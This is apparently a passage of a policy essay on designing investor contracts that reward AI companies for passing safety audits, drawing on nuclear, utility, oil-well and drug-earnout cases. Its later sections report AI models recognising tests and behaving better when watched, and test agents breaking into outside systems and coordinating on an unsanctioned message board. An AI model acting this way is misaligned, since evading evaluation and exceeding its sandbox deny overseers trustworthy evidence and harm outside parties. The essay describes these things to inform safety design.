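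AI companies share some of this exposure, since a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them. But Taylor and Wolak also point out that regulated revenues limited what a nuclear company could gain by taking excessive risks. An AI company that releases a stronger model first may take customers from its rivals, and those rivals would supply the inspectors.

### When reactor owners kept the profits

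After electricity deregulation began in the late 1990s, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent companies. These companies sold electricity at market prices and kept the profits, so their owners had much more to gain from running the plants hard. Some public-interest groups told the NRC that the new owners might cut corners and put off investment.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this fear using difference-in-differences. She compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that regulated utilities kept. For example, if unsafe events fell by five a year at the sold reactors and by three a year at the others, she would attribute a fall of two a year to the sale. This removes trends that affected the whole industry. She also controlled for differences in the plants' technology and size.

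Safety at the plants that were sold did not get worse and seemed to improve. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Workers also received less radiation. Unsafe events are rare, so her safety estimates were imprecise. Generation at these plants rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

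The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found much weaker effects. The effect on initiating events was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. The safest reading is that the sales did not visibly harm safety and that the evidence of an improvement is rather fragile.

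In her summary of the work, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took care because shutdowns were expensive. Once built, a reactor costs little to run, so every day offline loses a lot of profit, and a safety incident can keep it offline for months. Strong profit incentives can therefore support safety, but only if unsafe operation reliably leads to lost income. Hausman stresses that this requires a regulator able to close an unsafe plant. She also warns that this incentive may fail at a plant near the end of its life, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

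AI investors face a weaker version of this penalty. Few countries have a regulator that can routinely take a model off the market for safety reasons, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it suspended its two most advanced models in June 2026. A contract could strengthen the penalty by stopping payments to investors when an auditor withdraws approval and resuming them once the company fixes the problem.

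Hausman could count fires and malfunctions but could not measure the risk of a meltdown, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a catastrophe. That is plausible for reactors, where an initiating event can be the first step toward a meltdown. This gap in the data matters even more for AI, because nobody has shown that a company with fewer minor incidents is less likely to cause a disaster.

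### California's safety certificate

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with enormous liabilities from wildfires, including one that killed 85 people. That July, California passed a law, AB 1054, that made a safety document very valuable to utility shareholders. The law also set up a fund of about $21 billion to help pay for damage from future fires. Customers were to contribute roughly half of the money, and shareholders of the state's three large private utilities the other half.

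Each utility can apply for a safety certificate every year. To get one, it needs an approved plan for preventing fires, a safety committee on its board and an executive pay plan that regulators have approved. The law allows a pay plan to tie all bonuses to safety and cancel them after a fatal catastrophic fire, but doesn't require either.

The certificate matters most after a disaster. If a utility's equipment starts a fire, the fund can cover claims above roughly the first $1 billion. Regulators then decide whether the company acted prudently. They presume that a certified company did so unless somebody raises serious doubt. If they find that it acted imprudently, it usually has to repay the fund only up to a cap of 20% of the shareholders' investment in its wires. A company without a certificate must prove that it acted prudently, and the cap doesn't apply. Southern California Edison's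 cap is around $4 billion, so after a $15 billion fire the certificate could save its shareholders many billions.

AB 1054 also barred the three utilities from earning a shareholder return on their first $5 billion of fire safety spending. Utilities normally earn a profit on what they invest. If shareholders would have supplied half the money at a 10% return, the rule cost them about $250 million a year. It made shareholders contribute to the cost of safety, but they lost the same amount whether or not the spending prevented fires.

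The fund's first severe test was the Eaton Fire, which killed at least 18 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles in January 2025. Edison, which had received a new safety certificate only the month before the fire, later said that one of its idle power lines might have started it. State officials warned that claims could exhaust the fund, and in September 2025 California passed another law to add $18 billion, again from customers and shareholders. The law also denied shareholders a return on a further $6 billion of safety spending.

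The pay provisions do not look very strict either. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 that Edison executives' bonuses rose for 2024, although the company's safety record worsened that year.

One fire doesn't prove that the certificate failed. Since 2019, utilities have insulated lines, trimmed trees and cut off power in high winds, and fires might have been worse without the law. It is hard to tell how much of this work the certificate caused, because regulators also ordered some of it directly. But the certificate mostly confirmed that a company had plans and committees, and it still protected the company when a fire happened.

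The same weakness could affect a proposal for AI. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans and colleagues (2025) would link safety certification to a cap on an AI company's liability, on the nuclear model. The cap would attract investors, but it would also shrink their losses from the accidents that certification should prevent, so the public would gain only if certification made those accidents much less likely. Kierans and colleagues recognize the danger of superficial compliance and cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, which found that important safety problems persisted beneath formal procedures. A payment for passing the audit would avoid part of the problem of reduced losses, because shareholders would still face the full liability if the audit turned out to be wrong.

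### Money held until the site is safe

An oil well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater unless somebody plugs it. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a small company may prefer to take the profits and then go bankrupt. Many governments therefore require a bond, a financial guarantee, before drilling starts. The driller deposits cash or pays an insurer to promise the money, and the state uses it if the driller leaves the well unplugged. If the driller plugs the well, it gets its deposit back or the insurer's promise ends.

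Texas had long let many drillers avoid posting a bond, but tightened its rules in the early 2000s. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower used state records to compare companies before and after the bond requirement applied to them. About 6% of producers left the industry when it took effect. These were mostly small companies and tended to have poor environmental records. Among the companies that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average. Small companies also abandoned far fewer wells and broke fewer groundwater protection rules. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

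This is probably the best evidence from these industries that holding money against future harm changes behavior, and the bonds were small. A company with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond, which might not pay for plugging two. But an insurer had to be willing to issue the bond, and it would charge more or require collateral if the company had few assets and a bad record.

Frontier AI companies are much larger than these drillers, and insurers may refuse to cover them at all. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. The company or its investors would probably have to post an AI bond in cash or safe securities.

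American coal companies show why the form of the guarantee matters. Federal law requires them to guarantee the cost of restoring land after mining, but states could let financially strong companies "self-bond", or promise to pay without setting aside cash or buying a guarantee. Then coal prices fell, and Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Wyoming held about $411 million of Alpha's promises and settled for a priority claim to $61 million during the bankruptcy. It held about $486 million of Arch's promises and got a priority claim to $75 million.

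The companies later replaced most of these promises with outside guarantees, so the public narrowly avoided paying the whole difference. The promises depended on the companies' financial health and lost most of their value when the states needed them. An AI company's promise to compensate investors or the public after a failed audit would have the same defect, and so would a reserve of its own shares, because a serious accident would drive down the share price. An independent bank or trustee should hold the money, in assets whose value doesn't depend on AI. Rules that make banks defer part of their executives' bonuses follow a similar logic, although banks often pay the deferred part in their own shares.

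In 1990, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a more ambitious bond for activities whose dangers nobody yet understood. A company would deposit the best current estimate of the worst damage it might do. It would get money back, with interest, as it showed that the worst case was less bad than estimated, and the deposit would pay for any actual damage. The company would bear the burden of proof, and it would have a reason to fund safety research because good evidence would release its money sooner.

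The full version is impossible for frontier AI if the worst case is close to $2 trillion, the figure used earlier for a company worth $100 billion, but a partial version is feasible. For instance, Amazon could have put 10% of its $35 billion commitment to OpenAI into an outside account, with $700 million paid out after each of five stages of a model's release. If OpenAI's capital cost 15% a year and the account earned 4%, holding the full $3.5 billion for a year would cost about $385 million, which is expensive but would not stop a deal of this size.

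It is harder to decide when the company has earned its bond back. An inspector can confirm that an oil well has been plugged. An auditor can check whether an AI company fixed the flaws found at one stage before moving to the next, and whether it reported incidents on time. But no inspection can prove that a released model will never contribute to a disaster. If the bond's return depended on that proof, the company would never recover it, and investors would treat it as a tax.

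## How large the payment must be to change a release decision

A hypothetical company gives a sense of how much money it would take to outweigh the gain from an early release.

### A hypothetical early release

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has finished a new model. It can release the model to everyone now, or spend six months on a staged release with an audit. Releasing now adds $3 billion to the company's value, because revenue arrives sooner and fewer customers go to rivals. Releasing now also raises the chance of a serious incident from 1% to 5%. An incident would cost the company $20 billion in lost business, fines and compensation, and would cost outsiders another $200 billion that they never recover.

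| Effect of releasing now, on average | Owners | Outsiders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added company value | +$3.0 billion | $0 | +$3.0 billion |
| Cost of the extra 4 points of risk | −$0.8 billion | −$8.0 billion | −$8.8 billion |
| Total | +$2.2 billion | −$8.0 billion | −$5.8 billion |

These figures are invented, and the owners' preference depends heavily on the $20 billion. If an incident cost the company more than $75 billion, the owners would rather wait, since 4% of $75 billion is the $3 billion they gain by hurrying. So if courts could reliably take everything the company had, the owners would need no safety payment.

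### The smallest payment that works

Let M be the payment for passing the audit and g the decision-maker's gain from skipping care. A careful release passes with probability qₛ and a careless one with probability qᵤ. Care then earns qₛM on average, and carelessness earns qᵤM + g. Care is at least as attractive when qₛM ≥ qᵤM + g, or

M ≥ g / (qₛ − qᵤ).

An investor who owns 10% of the company gains $220 million from the early release. If the auditor passes 90% of careful releases and 30% of careless ones, M must be at least $220 million divided by 0.6, the difference between the pass rates, or about $367 million. With that payment, the investor expects $330 million from a careful release. The investor expects the same total from a careless one, with $110 million from the audit payment and $220 million from the early release, so a real contract should pay somewhat more. For all the owners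 together, the minimum is $3.67 billion.

The $200 billion of damage to outsiders affects whether the payment is worth making but not how large it must be, so it doesn't appear in the formula. If a government offered the owners $3.67 billion for passing, the government would pay $3.3 billion on average and spare outsiders $8 billion of expected damage. The owners would give up $2.2 billion and receive $3.3 billion, so both sides would gain.

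M is the difference between what the investor gets after a pass and after a failure, so taking $0.37 billion from an investor whose company fails gives the same incentive as paying $0.37 billion for a pass. But under this penalty, a careful investor would lose about $37 million on average to mistaken failures and also give up the gain from early release, so they would need some other reason to sign.

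In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) explains how to divide the sum when the recipient dislikes risk. The best contract departs furthest from a flat payment when the result is strong evidence about what the recipient did. In the hypothetical case, a pass is three times as likely after a careful release as after a careless one, while a failure is seven times as likely after a careless release as after a careful one. Failing is therefore stronger evidence than passing, so most of the $0.37 billion should be a penalty for failing.

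The required payment is very sensitive to the quality of the audit.

| Careful releases that pass | Careless releases that pass | Minimum for a 10% holder | Minimum for all owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | $0.24 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 90% | 30% | $0.37 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 90% | 60% | $0.73 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 60% | 30% | $0.73 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 90% | 80% | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |

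An audit that wrongly fails 40% of careful releases requires as large a payment as one that wrongly passes 60% of careless ones. If careful and careless releases pass equally often, no payment can change the decision. A company could collect the money for a milestone such as six months in staged release by waiting six months and learning nothing. Such a milestone may still appeal to drafters because an early release could never pass, so nobody can fake it.

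### Paying later, or waiting less

Some evidence about a release appears only after people have used the model for a while. Holmström argues that pay should depend on late information when it reveals something new about the recipient's conduct, and suspects that executives can still sell their shares too soon. But investors value later money less. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the 10% holder's $0.37 billion payment would have to rise by 52%, to $0.56 billion, if it arrived after three years.

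A three-year wait therefore reduces the required sum only if it widens the gap between the two pass rates by more than 52%. If the gap is already 60 percentage points, the wait would have to raise it above 91 points, which is probably unrealistic. If the first audit is weak and the gap is only 20 points, raising it to 31 would be enough. Delaying payment is most useful when nobody can judge the release well at the time.

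The drafter can also reduce g by asking for a shorter delay. Suppose a three-month rollout would cost the company $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion and lower the risk of an incident to 2% instead of 1%. The owners' gain from skipping it would be $0.9 billion, and the minimum payment for all of them would fall from $3.67 billion to $1.5 billion. Society would still get $5.1 billion of the $5.8 billion benefit.

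*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for models that can help both to attack and to defend computer systems. If attackers and defenders receive a model on the same day, the defenders may be no safer than before. Releasing it to defenders first gives them an advantage, and the best length for this head start balances their benefit against the developer's cost of delay. A staged release helps with this kind of risk because defenders get the model first, so a contract should specify who gets early access as well as the number of months.

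### Where the money goes and who decides

If all the owners agree to forfeit $3.67 billion to the company when the model fails its audit, they get the money back through the value of their shares, because they own the company. If only one investor, with a 10% stake, has its shares canceled after a failure, the other owners' shares become more valuable. That investor now prefers a careful release, but the owners as a group still gain $2.2 billion from an early one. A bonus paid by the company has the same problem, because the owners are paying themselves.

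Holmström proved a more general version of this point in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If a contract divides everything a team produces among its members, it can't lead all of them to put in the right amount of effort. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found an exception when members dislike risk. A contract that punishes every member but one after a bad result can sometimes work without sending money outside the team, though large investors seem unlikely to sign one.

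The forfeited money should therefore go to a recipient that has no say over the release and no shares in the company. This rules out the OpenAI Foundation, for example. It owns OpenAI shares and appoints the company's directors, so part of the money would stay with the group that decides on the release. The recipient should not choose the auditor either, because it would profit if the company missed the milestone.

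The payment also has to reach people who can affect the release. Paying a 10% holder $0.37 billion is enough only if that holder can block an early release. Otherwise the other owners still gain $1.98 billion by releasing early and have no reason to wait. If shareholders decided by simple majority, the contract would have to cover slightly more than half of the shares and would cost at least $1.8 billion.

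An investor without a vote, such as Amazon at Anthropic, would need another way to influence the release, so the contract is most likely to work with an investor whose money the company still needs.

Influential investors often have other business with the company, which increases g. Suppose the 10% holder also sells computing power and would earn an extra $0.3 billion from the early release. Its total gain would be $0.52 billion, and the minimum payment would rise from $0.37 billion to $0.87 billion. A chief executive who owned 1% of the company and had no other interest in the release date would gain $22 million, so the minimum payment would be about $37 million. Paying the person who decides is much cheaper than paying all the owners, provided that the owners don't make up the executive's loss or replace the executive.

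### When the audit covers only part of the work

Auditors can't measure everything that makes a release safe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks where pay depends on only some of them. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on students' scores in basic skills may prepare students for the test and spend less time on writing or creative thinking.

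If the auditor measures one task perfectly and another not at all, the best payment for an extra hour on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂d,

where B₁ is the value of that hour, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and d is how much time the first task takes away from the second.

Suppose an extra hour of audited tests reduces expected harm by $1,000, and an hour spent looking for unfamiliar dangers reduces it by $3,000. If each extra hour of testing takes 20 minutes away from that search, the best payment for the extra hour is $1,000 minus a third of $3,000, which is zero. Paying for more tests would achieve nothing, even though the tests are useful and the auditor measures them perfectly. If each extra hour took 30 minutes away from the search, paying for more tests would increase expected harm.

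In a more extreme case, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If careful work is essential and competes for the same hours, Holmström and Milgrom show that the homeowner should pay a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that the builder will do some careful work without extra pay. Many safety researchers would probably do the same, but a large audit bonus might lead their managers to move them to work that the auditor checks.

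In one example from Holmström's lecture, Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products and measured their results daily. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties. Holmström also thinks that pressure on BP's exploration division probably contributed to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, because finding oil is easier to measure than following safety rules strictly.

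The builder's case doesn't show that AI companies should avoid safety payments. The fixed sum works for the builder because it removes the reward for speed, but an AI company's owners will still profit from an early release, whatever the safety contract contains. In Holmström's analysis, two essential tasks that compete directly for the same time need equally strong incentives. If the reward for speed can't be reduced, paying nothing for safety leaves the existing imbalance in place.

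A broader audit would reduce the distortion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine a company's practices as well as its systems, with deep access to confidential information. If a payment would be hard to calibrate, the contract can set a rule instead, such as forbidding a wider release until the current stage has ended. Holmström and Milgrom found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company could similarly keep a team to look for unfamiliar dangers, with pay that doesn't depend on the audit.

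### When the only evidence is an accident

If an investor skipped the audit and paid whenever no serious incident happened, the payment would have to be far larger. A careful release avoids an incident 99% of the time and a careless one 95% of the time. Because the difference is only 4 percentage points, M for all owners together rises from $3.67 billion to $55 billion. Adding the $20 billion that an incident already costs them gives $75 billion, which is how large the loss from an incident would have to be for them to wait without any contract.

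*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the best contract for a situation like this. A manager runs a project that earns steady profits but occasionally causes a large loss. The other party bears the loss and can't observe whether the manager takes care. Carelessness gives the manager a benefit B per unit of time and raises the accident rate by Δλ. To make care worthwhile, the manager must lose at least B/Δλ from each accident. This has the same form as the formula for M, with the difference in accident rates in place of the difference in pass rates.

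Limited liability makes such a penalty difficult, because a manager who has nothing to forfeit can't be penalized. The contract therefore begins with a period in which the manager receives no money but earns a claim on future pay, which grows as long as no accident happens. Once the claim is large enough, the project can expand. After a longer period without accidents, the manager starts to receive pay. Expansion usually comes first because it benefits both parties, while pay benefits only the manager.

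An accident reduces the manager's claim and stops the payments until the manager has rebuilt a good record. If the remaining claim is too small to cover the penalty for another accident, the project has to shrink. The manager gains less from carelessness on a smaller project, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. Biais and colleagues treat shrinking as a last resort because it is wasteful when the project is profitable.

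The owners of the hypothetical company have $100 billion to lose. If an incident cost them $75 billion, they would have $25 billion left and couldn't pay a second penalty of the same size. Under the rule that Biais and colleagues derive, the company would have to shrink to a third of its original size. The benefit from another careless release would then be $1 billion instead of $3 billion, and a $25 billion loss would be enough to deter it. For an AI company, shrinking could mean returning a model to an earlier release stage with fewer users.

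Investors already use a milder version of this contract. Biais and colleagues cite research by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that venture capitalists often make new funding depend on financial and other milestones, and do so more often when the conflict of interest between founder and investor seems more severe.

The model fits an ordinary AI investor less well than this suggests. In the model, the party who designs the contract bears the cost of accidents, so it wants the manager to prevent them. In the hypothetical case, the owners bear only $20 billion of an accident's $220 billion cost. Care would save them $0.8 billion on average and cost them $3 billion, so they wouldn't ask for it. A government or an insurer that had to pay for the damage would have a much stronger reason to insist on these terms. Biais and colleagues suggest that regulators use them, and recommend basing managers'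 pay on long records and cutting it after large losses.

They also assume that both parties keep to the contract, but after an accident both might prefer to cancel a costly reduction in the company's size. The threat of losing future pay also does little to deter a disaster so severe that the company would not survive it anyway. An audit before release avoids some of these problems, and in the hypothetical case it reduces the required payment by more than 90%.

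### What customers already pay for

The calculations so far have treated the gain from carelessness as fixed, but customers can reduce it by paying more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells model access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates fees with the businesses, which can pay for further training before they compete for customers.

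When the chatbot makes a harmful mistake, the agency using it bears the cost. More safety training data makes mistakes rarer, but with diminishing returns. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because each can use its lower accident costs to win sales from the others. The provider may spend too little because its training helps every customer, but it can charge them for only part of the benefit.

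The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider negotiates to keep half of the benefit from its training, charges a flat subscription on top of its running costs, and has customers who still do some training of their own. If its training carries over moderately well to their work, it would build up only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. A subsidy for the provider could help close the gap, and so might a payment for passing an audit if the payment depended on that training.

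In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider would not change how much anyone spent on safety. The provider would charge higher fees instead. Minimum safety standards could increase spending, but very strict ones might drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce these standards perfectly, that the businesses are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out. The model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Customers may therefore give an AI company a good reason to stop a travel chatbot from giving bad legal advice. But customers have much less reason to pay for reducing the 4-point increase in risk in the hypothetical case, because most of the $200 billion of damage would probably fall on other people.

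## Writing the safety milestone

A court can't enforce a promise to pay "if the company releases the model safely" until it decides what "safely" means, and each side would bring experts to argue for its own meaning. The drafter needs to tie payment to an event that an outsider can confirm, such as a completed process, a test result, a period without serious incidents or an independent expert's judgment.

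### Four kinds of condition

A process condition releases investors' returns once the company has taken agreed steps, such as finishing an audit or keeping a model with 1,000 users for 60 days. The steps are easy to prove, and investors know roughly how long they will have to wait. The condition rewards patience and good records, and a company can game it by choosing 1,000 users who will only write emails with the model. The public bears most of the uncertainty, because investors collect their money even if the audit finds serious problems. Anthropic already commissions a review of this kind. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but doesn't assess how well they worked.

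A test condition pays investors if the model reaches a fixed score, such as refusing all of 100 requests for help with a biological weapon. It gives the company a reason to fix the faults that the test covers, and less reason to look for others. It also encourages the company to repeat the test until the model passes. A model that complies with 2% of such requests has about a 13% chance of refusing 100 in a row. If the company can take the test five times and submit its best result, the chance rises to 51%, so the contract should count every attempt. Investors bear the risk that a good model fails through bad luck, while the public is exposed to any danger that nobody thought to test.

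An incident condition pays if nothing seriously bad happens for, say, a year after release. This is closest to what the public wants, but a careless company will usually collect too, so the payment would have to be very large. The company can improve its odds by looking less hard for incidents or by blaming them on users. Investors' returns also depend heavily on luck, since one determined criminal could cost them the payment.

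An expert panel can consider dangers that nobody listed when the parties signed. The company then has a reason to persuade the panel, with better evidence or better lobbying, and investors can't easily predict the outcome. The drafter also has to decide what happens when the panel can't tell how high the risk is. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. On evidence like that, investors would receive nothing under a contract that pays only if the panel finds the risk low, but the full amount under one that pays unless the panel finds the risk high. Requiring a finding of low risk protects the public, but investors will want more money in return.

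### The Celgene deadline

Drug and device companies have used milestone payments for years, and two large lawsuits show how the wording can fail. In 2019 Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene. For each Celgene share it paid $50 in cash, one of its own shares and a contingent value right, which is a claim that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens by a deadline. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026), each right would pay $9, or more than $6 billion in total, if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three Celgene products, each by its own deadline. If Bristol-Myers missed even one deadline, it would owe nothing and the agreement would end.

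The first approval came in time. The second, for a cancer treatment, was due by December 31, 2020, but the FDA granted it on February 5, 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). The 36-day delay cost the holders the whole $9, although the treatment was no less safe or effective than in December.

Bristol-Myers controlled the application and stood to save billions by being slightly late. The contract therefore required it to make "Diligent Efforts". UMB Bank, acting as the holders' trustee, sued in June 2021 and alleged that Bristol-Myers had not made them. The courts then spent years on whether UMB was entitled to sue. Investors who owned most of the rights had appointed UMB, but they owned them through brokers, and the contract let only registered holders appoint a trustee. A judge dismissed the case for that reason in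 2024. The Second Circuit revived it in August 2026, partly because Bristol-Myers had accepted the appointment when it was made. By then more than five years had passed since the deadline, and the courts still had not decided whether Bristol-Myers had been diligent.

Holders may also be unable to enforce such a contract themselves. In May 2026 the same judge ruled that one former Celgene shareholder had no right to do so, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026) reported. A safety contract should therefore specify who can sue and treat people who invest through a broker as holders.

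Better payment terms would have left less money in dispute. If the payment had shrunk by 1% for each week of delay, the holders would have received about $8.54 per right, and Bristol-Myers would have saved roughly $330 million instead of $6.4 billion. The contract could also have set a separate payment for each approval. If three approvals each have an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three will is only 51%. A payment that depends on completing all three stages of a model's release has the same weakness.

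Bristol-Myers gained from missing its deadline. A deadline in an AI contract would instead add to the pressure to hurry. A private auditor who wants repeat business is also easier to rush than the FDA.

### Auris and the closed route

In 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached ten milestones. *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, describes the bargain and its collapse. Two milestones depended on sales, and the other eight on "510(k) premarket notification", the FDA's faster route for a device that closely resembles one already on the market. J&J promised to pursue these approvals as hard as it would for its own "priority" devices, and not to let the cost of the payments influence its decisions.

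J&J met none of the deadlines. Within days of completing the purchase, it made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete against Verb, a robot J&J was already developing. The contest took more than 80 Auris staff off their planned work. iPlatform won, but J&J then decided to combine the two robots, which it expected to add a year. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figure improved once he considered what would happen to the milestone payments.

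In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. The companies could still apply through De Novo, a route for novel devices that typically requires more data. J&J's regulatory staff expected no significant delay. But in April 2020 J&J wrote down the value of all the milestones to zero, citing the FDA's change, and recorded a gain of about $984 million. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform.

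After a ten-day trial, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled in September 2024 that J&J had broken its promise of effort and had acted to avoid the payments. She also held that J&J should have pursued De Novo approval and treated it as equivalent to 510(k) for the first iPlatform milestone. She calculated damages by multiplying each missed payment by the probability the parties had assigned to it at the time of the deal. This came to 75% of the first milestone's $400 million and 80% of the $750 million for five later ones, or $900 million in all. She added about $61 million for fraud over a separate $100 million milestone. J&J's chief executive had presented that milestone as almost certain without telling Auris that a patient had died in a related study and that the FDA was investigating.

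In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court removed the $300 million for the first milestone and upheld the other damages. Justice LeGrow reasoned that the parties had named 510(k) in every regulatory milestone, that De Novo already existed when they signed, and that the FDA had expressed doubts about using 510(k) for iPlatform. The parties could have written "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway" but didn't. The court upheld damages for the later milestones because J&J could have won a first approval through De Novo and then used 510(k) for the rest. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders, put the final judgment at about $811 million.

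An AI milestone that named a single government test would be just as fragile. The agency might replace the test or stop offering it, and the test would become useless once every model passed. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) relays a law firm's advice to consider what happens if a regulator drops or changes the named approval, even if that seems unlikely. An AI contract could name a test "or a successor that the auditor confirms is at least as demanding".

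The promise of effort held up much better, because the judge could compare J&J's work on iPlatform with its work on a similar device, an orthopedic robot called Velys. J&J had treated Velys as a priority and had plainly treated iPlatform worse. An AI company could promise to give the auditor the same computing power and technical support that it gives its own launch team. That would be easier to enforce than a promise of "best efforts" to be safe.

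Auris had also planned its product around the milestones. It wanted to get the robot approved for simple operations first, then use that approval as the basis for seeking approval for harder ones. The trial judge thought this was sensible for a surgical robot. An AI company could use the same approach to avoid scrutiny, by submitting a limited version of a model to the auditor and adding more dangerous abilities in later updates.

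### Safety policies that their authors can rewrite

A drafter could save a lot of work by paying investors if the company follows its own published safety policy, but the company can change that policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how this happened at Anthropic. The company described its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections, which implied that it would pause if the protections weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that language. It kept its existing protections and added regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

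Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Williams and Freund largely accept this, and they also point out that earlier versions let Anthropic lower its protections if rivals didn't match them. The original promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical and thinks the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

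A contract that paid for compliance with "the Responsible Scaling Policy" would have changed its meaning that February without any investor signing anything. Anthropic issued four more versions by July 8. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. But Anthropic's board approves all changes after consulting the trust, so any board meeting could make an investor's contract easier or harder to satisfy.

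The drafter can avoid this by attaching a dated copy of the policy to the contract, though the copy may preserve the policy's mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic admitted it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month limit. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. If $1 billion had depended on meeting the three-month limit, the company would probably have submitted the worse tests on time. The contract should let the company replace a requirement once the auditor confirms in writing that the new one protects the public at least as well.

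The company's own judgment of its safety is also a poor milestone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Delaware courts would require a party with such discretion to use it in good faith, but an honest executive who was too optimistic would meet that standard.

### Models that recognize tests

An AI model, unlike a surgical robot under FDA review, might behave better because it is being watched. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". The UK AI Security Institute reported a possible example in October 2026. It replayed a scenario in which an earlier Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test, so the drop in attacks may mean that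 they had become safer or that they recognized the test.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and does nothing harmful in those. The auditor will see harm in only 1% of tests, and the model will pass if the limit is 2%. The contract could penalize a model for saying that it is being tested, but the company might then train it not to mention its suspicion.

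A better milestone would let the auditor return a verdict of "inconclusive", which would keep the model at its current release stage without canceling the payment. The company would then have a reason to help build tests that resemble real work. The auditor could also compare the test results with the model's behavior among real users at the previous stage, which isn't possible with a single audit before launch.

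### Harm before release

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests, with no customer involved. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access.

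A contract that counted only harm from customers' use would have excluded all of these incidents. It would also exclude harm from a company's internal use of a model, which may begin months before the public launch. Anthropic's policy covers some unreleased models, but mainly those that Anthropic itself has judged significantly riskier than earlier ones. An investor's contract can instead count incidents from the first time the company runs the model.

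### A sample clause

The following clause describes a hypothetical $100 million payment to investors for a three-stage release. It relies mainly on completed steps and uses fixed tests for a few specific dangers. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **The Model** is the trained system whose digital fingerprint the Auditor records before Stage One, together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. Any copy, or any system that the Company trains from it, is also the Model.
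2. **Deployment** starts when the Company first uses the Model for anything except a test. Use by employees or by other AI systems counts. A test also counts if the Model can reach the internet or an outside computer.
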